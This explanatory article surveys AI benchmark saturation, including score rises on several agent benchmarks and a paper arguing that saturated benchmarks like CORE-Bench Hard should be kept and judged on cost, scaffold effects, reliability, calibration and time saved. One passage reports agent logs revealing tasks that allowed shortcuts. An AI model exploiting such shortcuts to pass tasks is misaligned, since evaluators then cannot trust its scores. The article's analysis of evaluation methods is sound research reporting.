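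Scores have also risen quickly on benchmarks with longer tasks. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23% to 80% in under nine months. OSWorld 2.0 excludes text-only and short tasks, yet its best binary score rose by at least half within about five months. Burnham had already noticed that scores on such tests can jump suddenly, as when Claude Mythos scored 80% on a long-context benchmark where earlier models had scored below 40%.

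Benchmarks of work that is hard to grade have been slower to saturate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November 2026 on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. But scores on the Remote Labor Index, which also uses human graders, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in its first 13 months.

Models have scored lowest on unsolved problems, but a problem becomes less useful once someone publishes a solution, because later models may learn it in training. Epoch AI plans to compare later models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended. For a model trained after October 2026, that would leave at most 51 of the 68 Erdős problems, probably the hardest ones.

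Burnham's list was a good guide to where headroom remained in May. It is less useful for predicting how long that headroom will last, because models can improve quickly at several of the listed things at once.

### The case for keeping a full benchmark

Designers could also keep an old benchmark and measure something other than accuracy. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, using CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. They argue that the usual practice, which they call "retire-and-replace", suits developers competing on accuracy better than people who want to use the agents.

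Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose problems in the benchmark. Once agents reached near-perfect scores, problems showed up in their logs: 15 tasks had errors and 20 allowed shortcuts. After repairs and additions, the new version had 39 tasks. The best agent solved all of them and several others solved 38, so accuracy still could not distinguish the top agents.

Models with similar accuracy could still differ in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex matched the accuracy of GPT-5.4 at its high setting for about 60% less. FrontierCode 2.0 shows a similar difference, although its scores are well below the ceiling. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 at high effort cost an average of $6.72 per task, while Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 for a nearly identical score. Cost is therefore worth reporting whether or not a benchmark is close to saturation.

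Scores also still depended on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 94.9% of the tasks when run in OpenAI's coding tool but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, an open-source scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

The evidence on reliability is less convincing. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times and found that the most accurate one was also the most consistent, but the two measures are almost bound to agree when scores are near 100%. If an agent passes 97% of tasks on average, two runs can be expected to differ on at most about 6% of them, so consistency, like accuracy, has little room left to improve.

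The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence predicted failures no better than chance. Someone using these agents would not know which results to check, and an accuracy score does not measure this problem.

Finally, Nadgir and colleagues measured how much time GPT-5.4 saves people. Five of the team made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers, 25 with GPT-5.4 and 25 without. The unaided attempts took 2.11 times as long. The true saving may be larger, because five of the unaided attempts hit the three-hour limit and none of the aided ones did. In 19 of the 25 aided attempts, GPT-5.4 needed no help after the initial set-up.

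The participants also co-wrote the study, and they had no verified results to check their answers against. The 20 papers were not CORE-Bench tasks. The experiment is a good argument for measuring what agents do for people once the agents can do a type of work, but researchers could run it without keeping the old benchmark.
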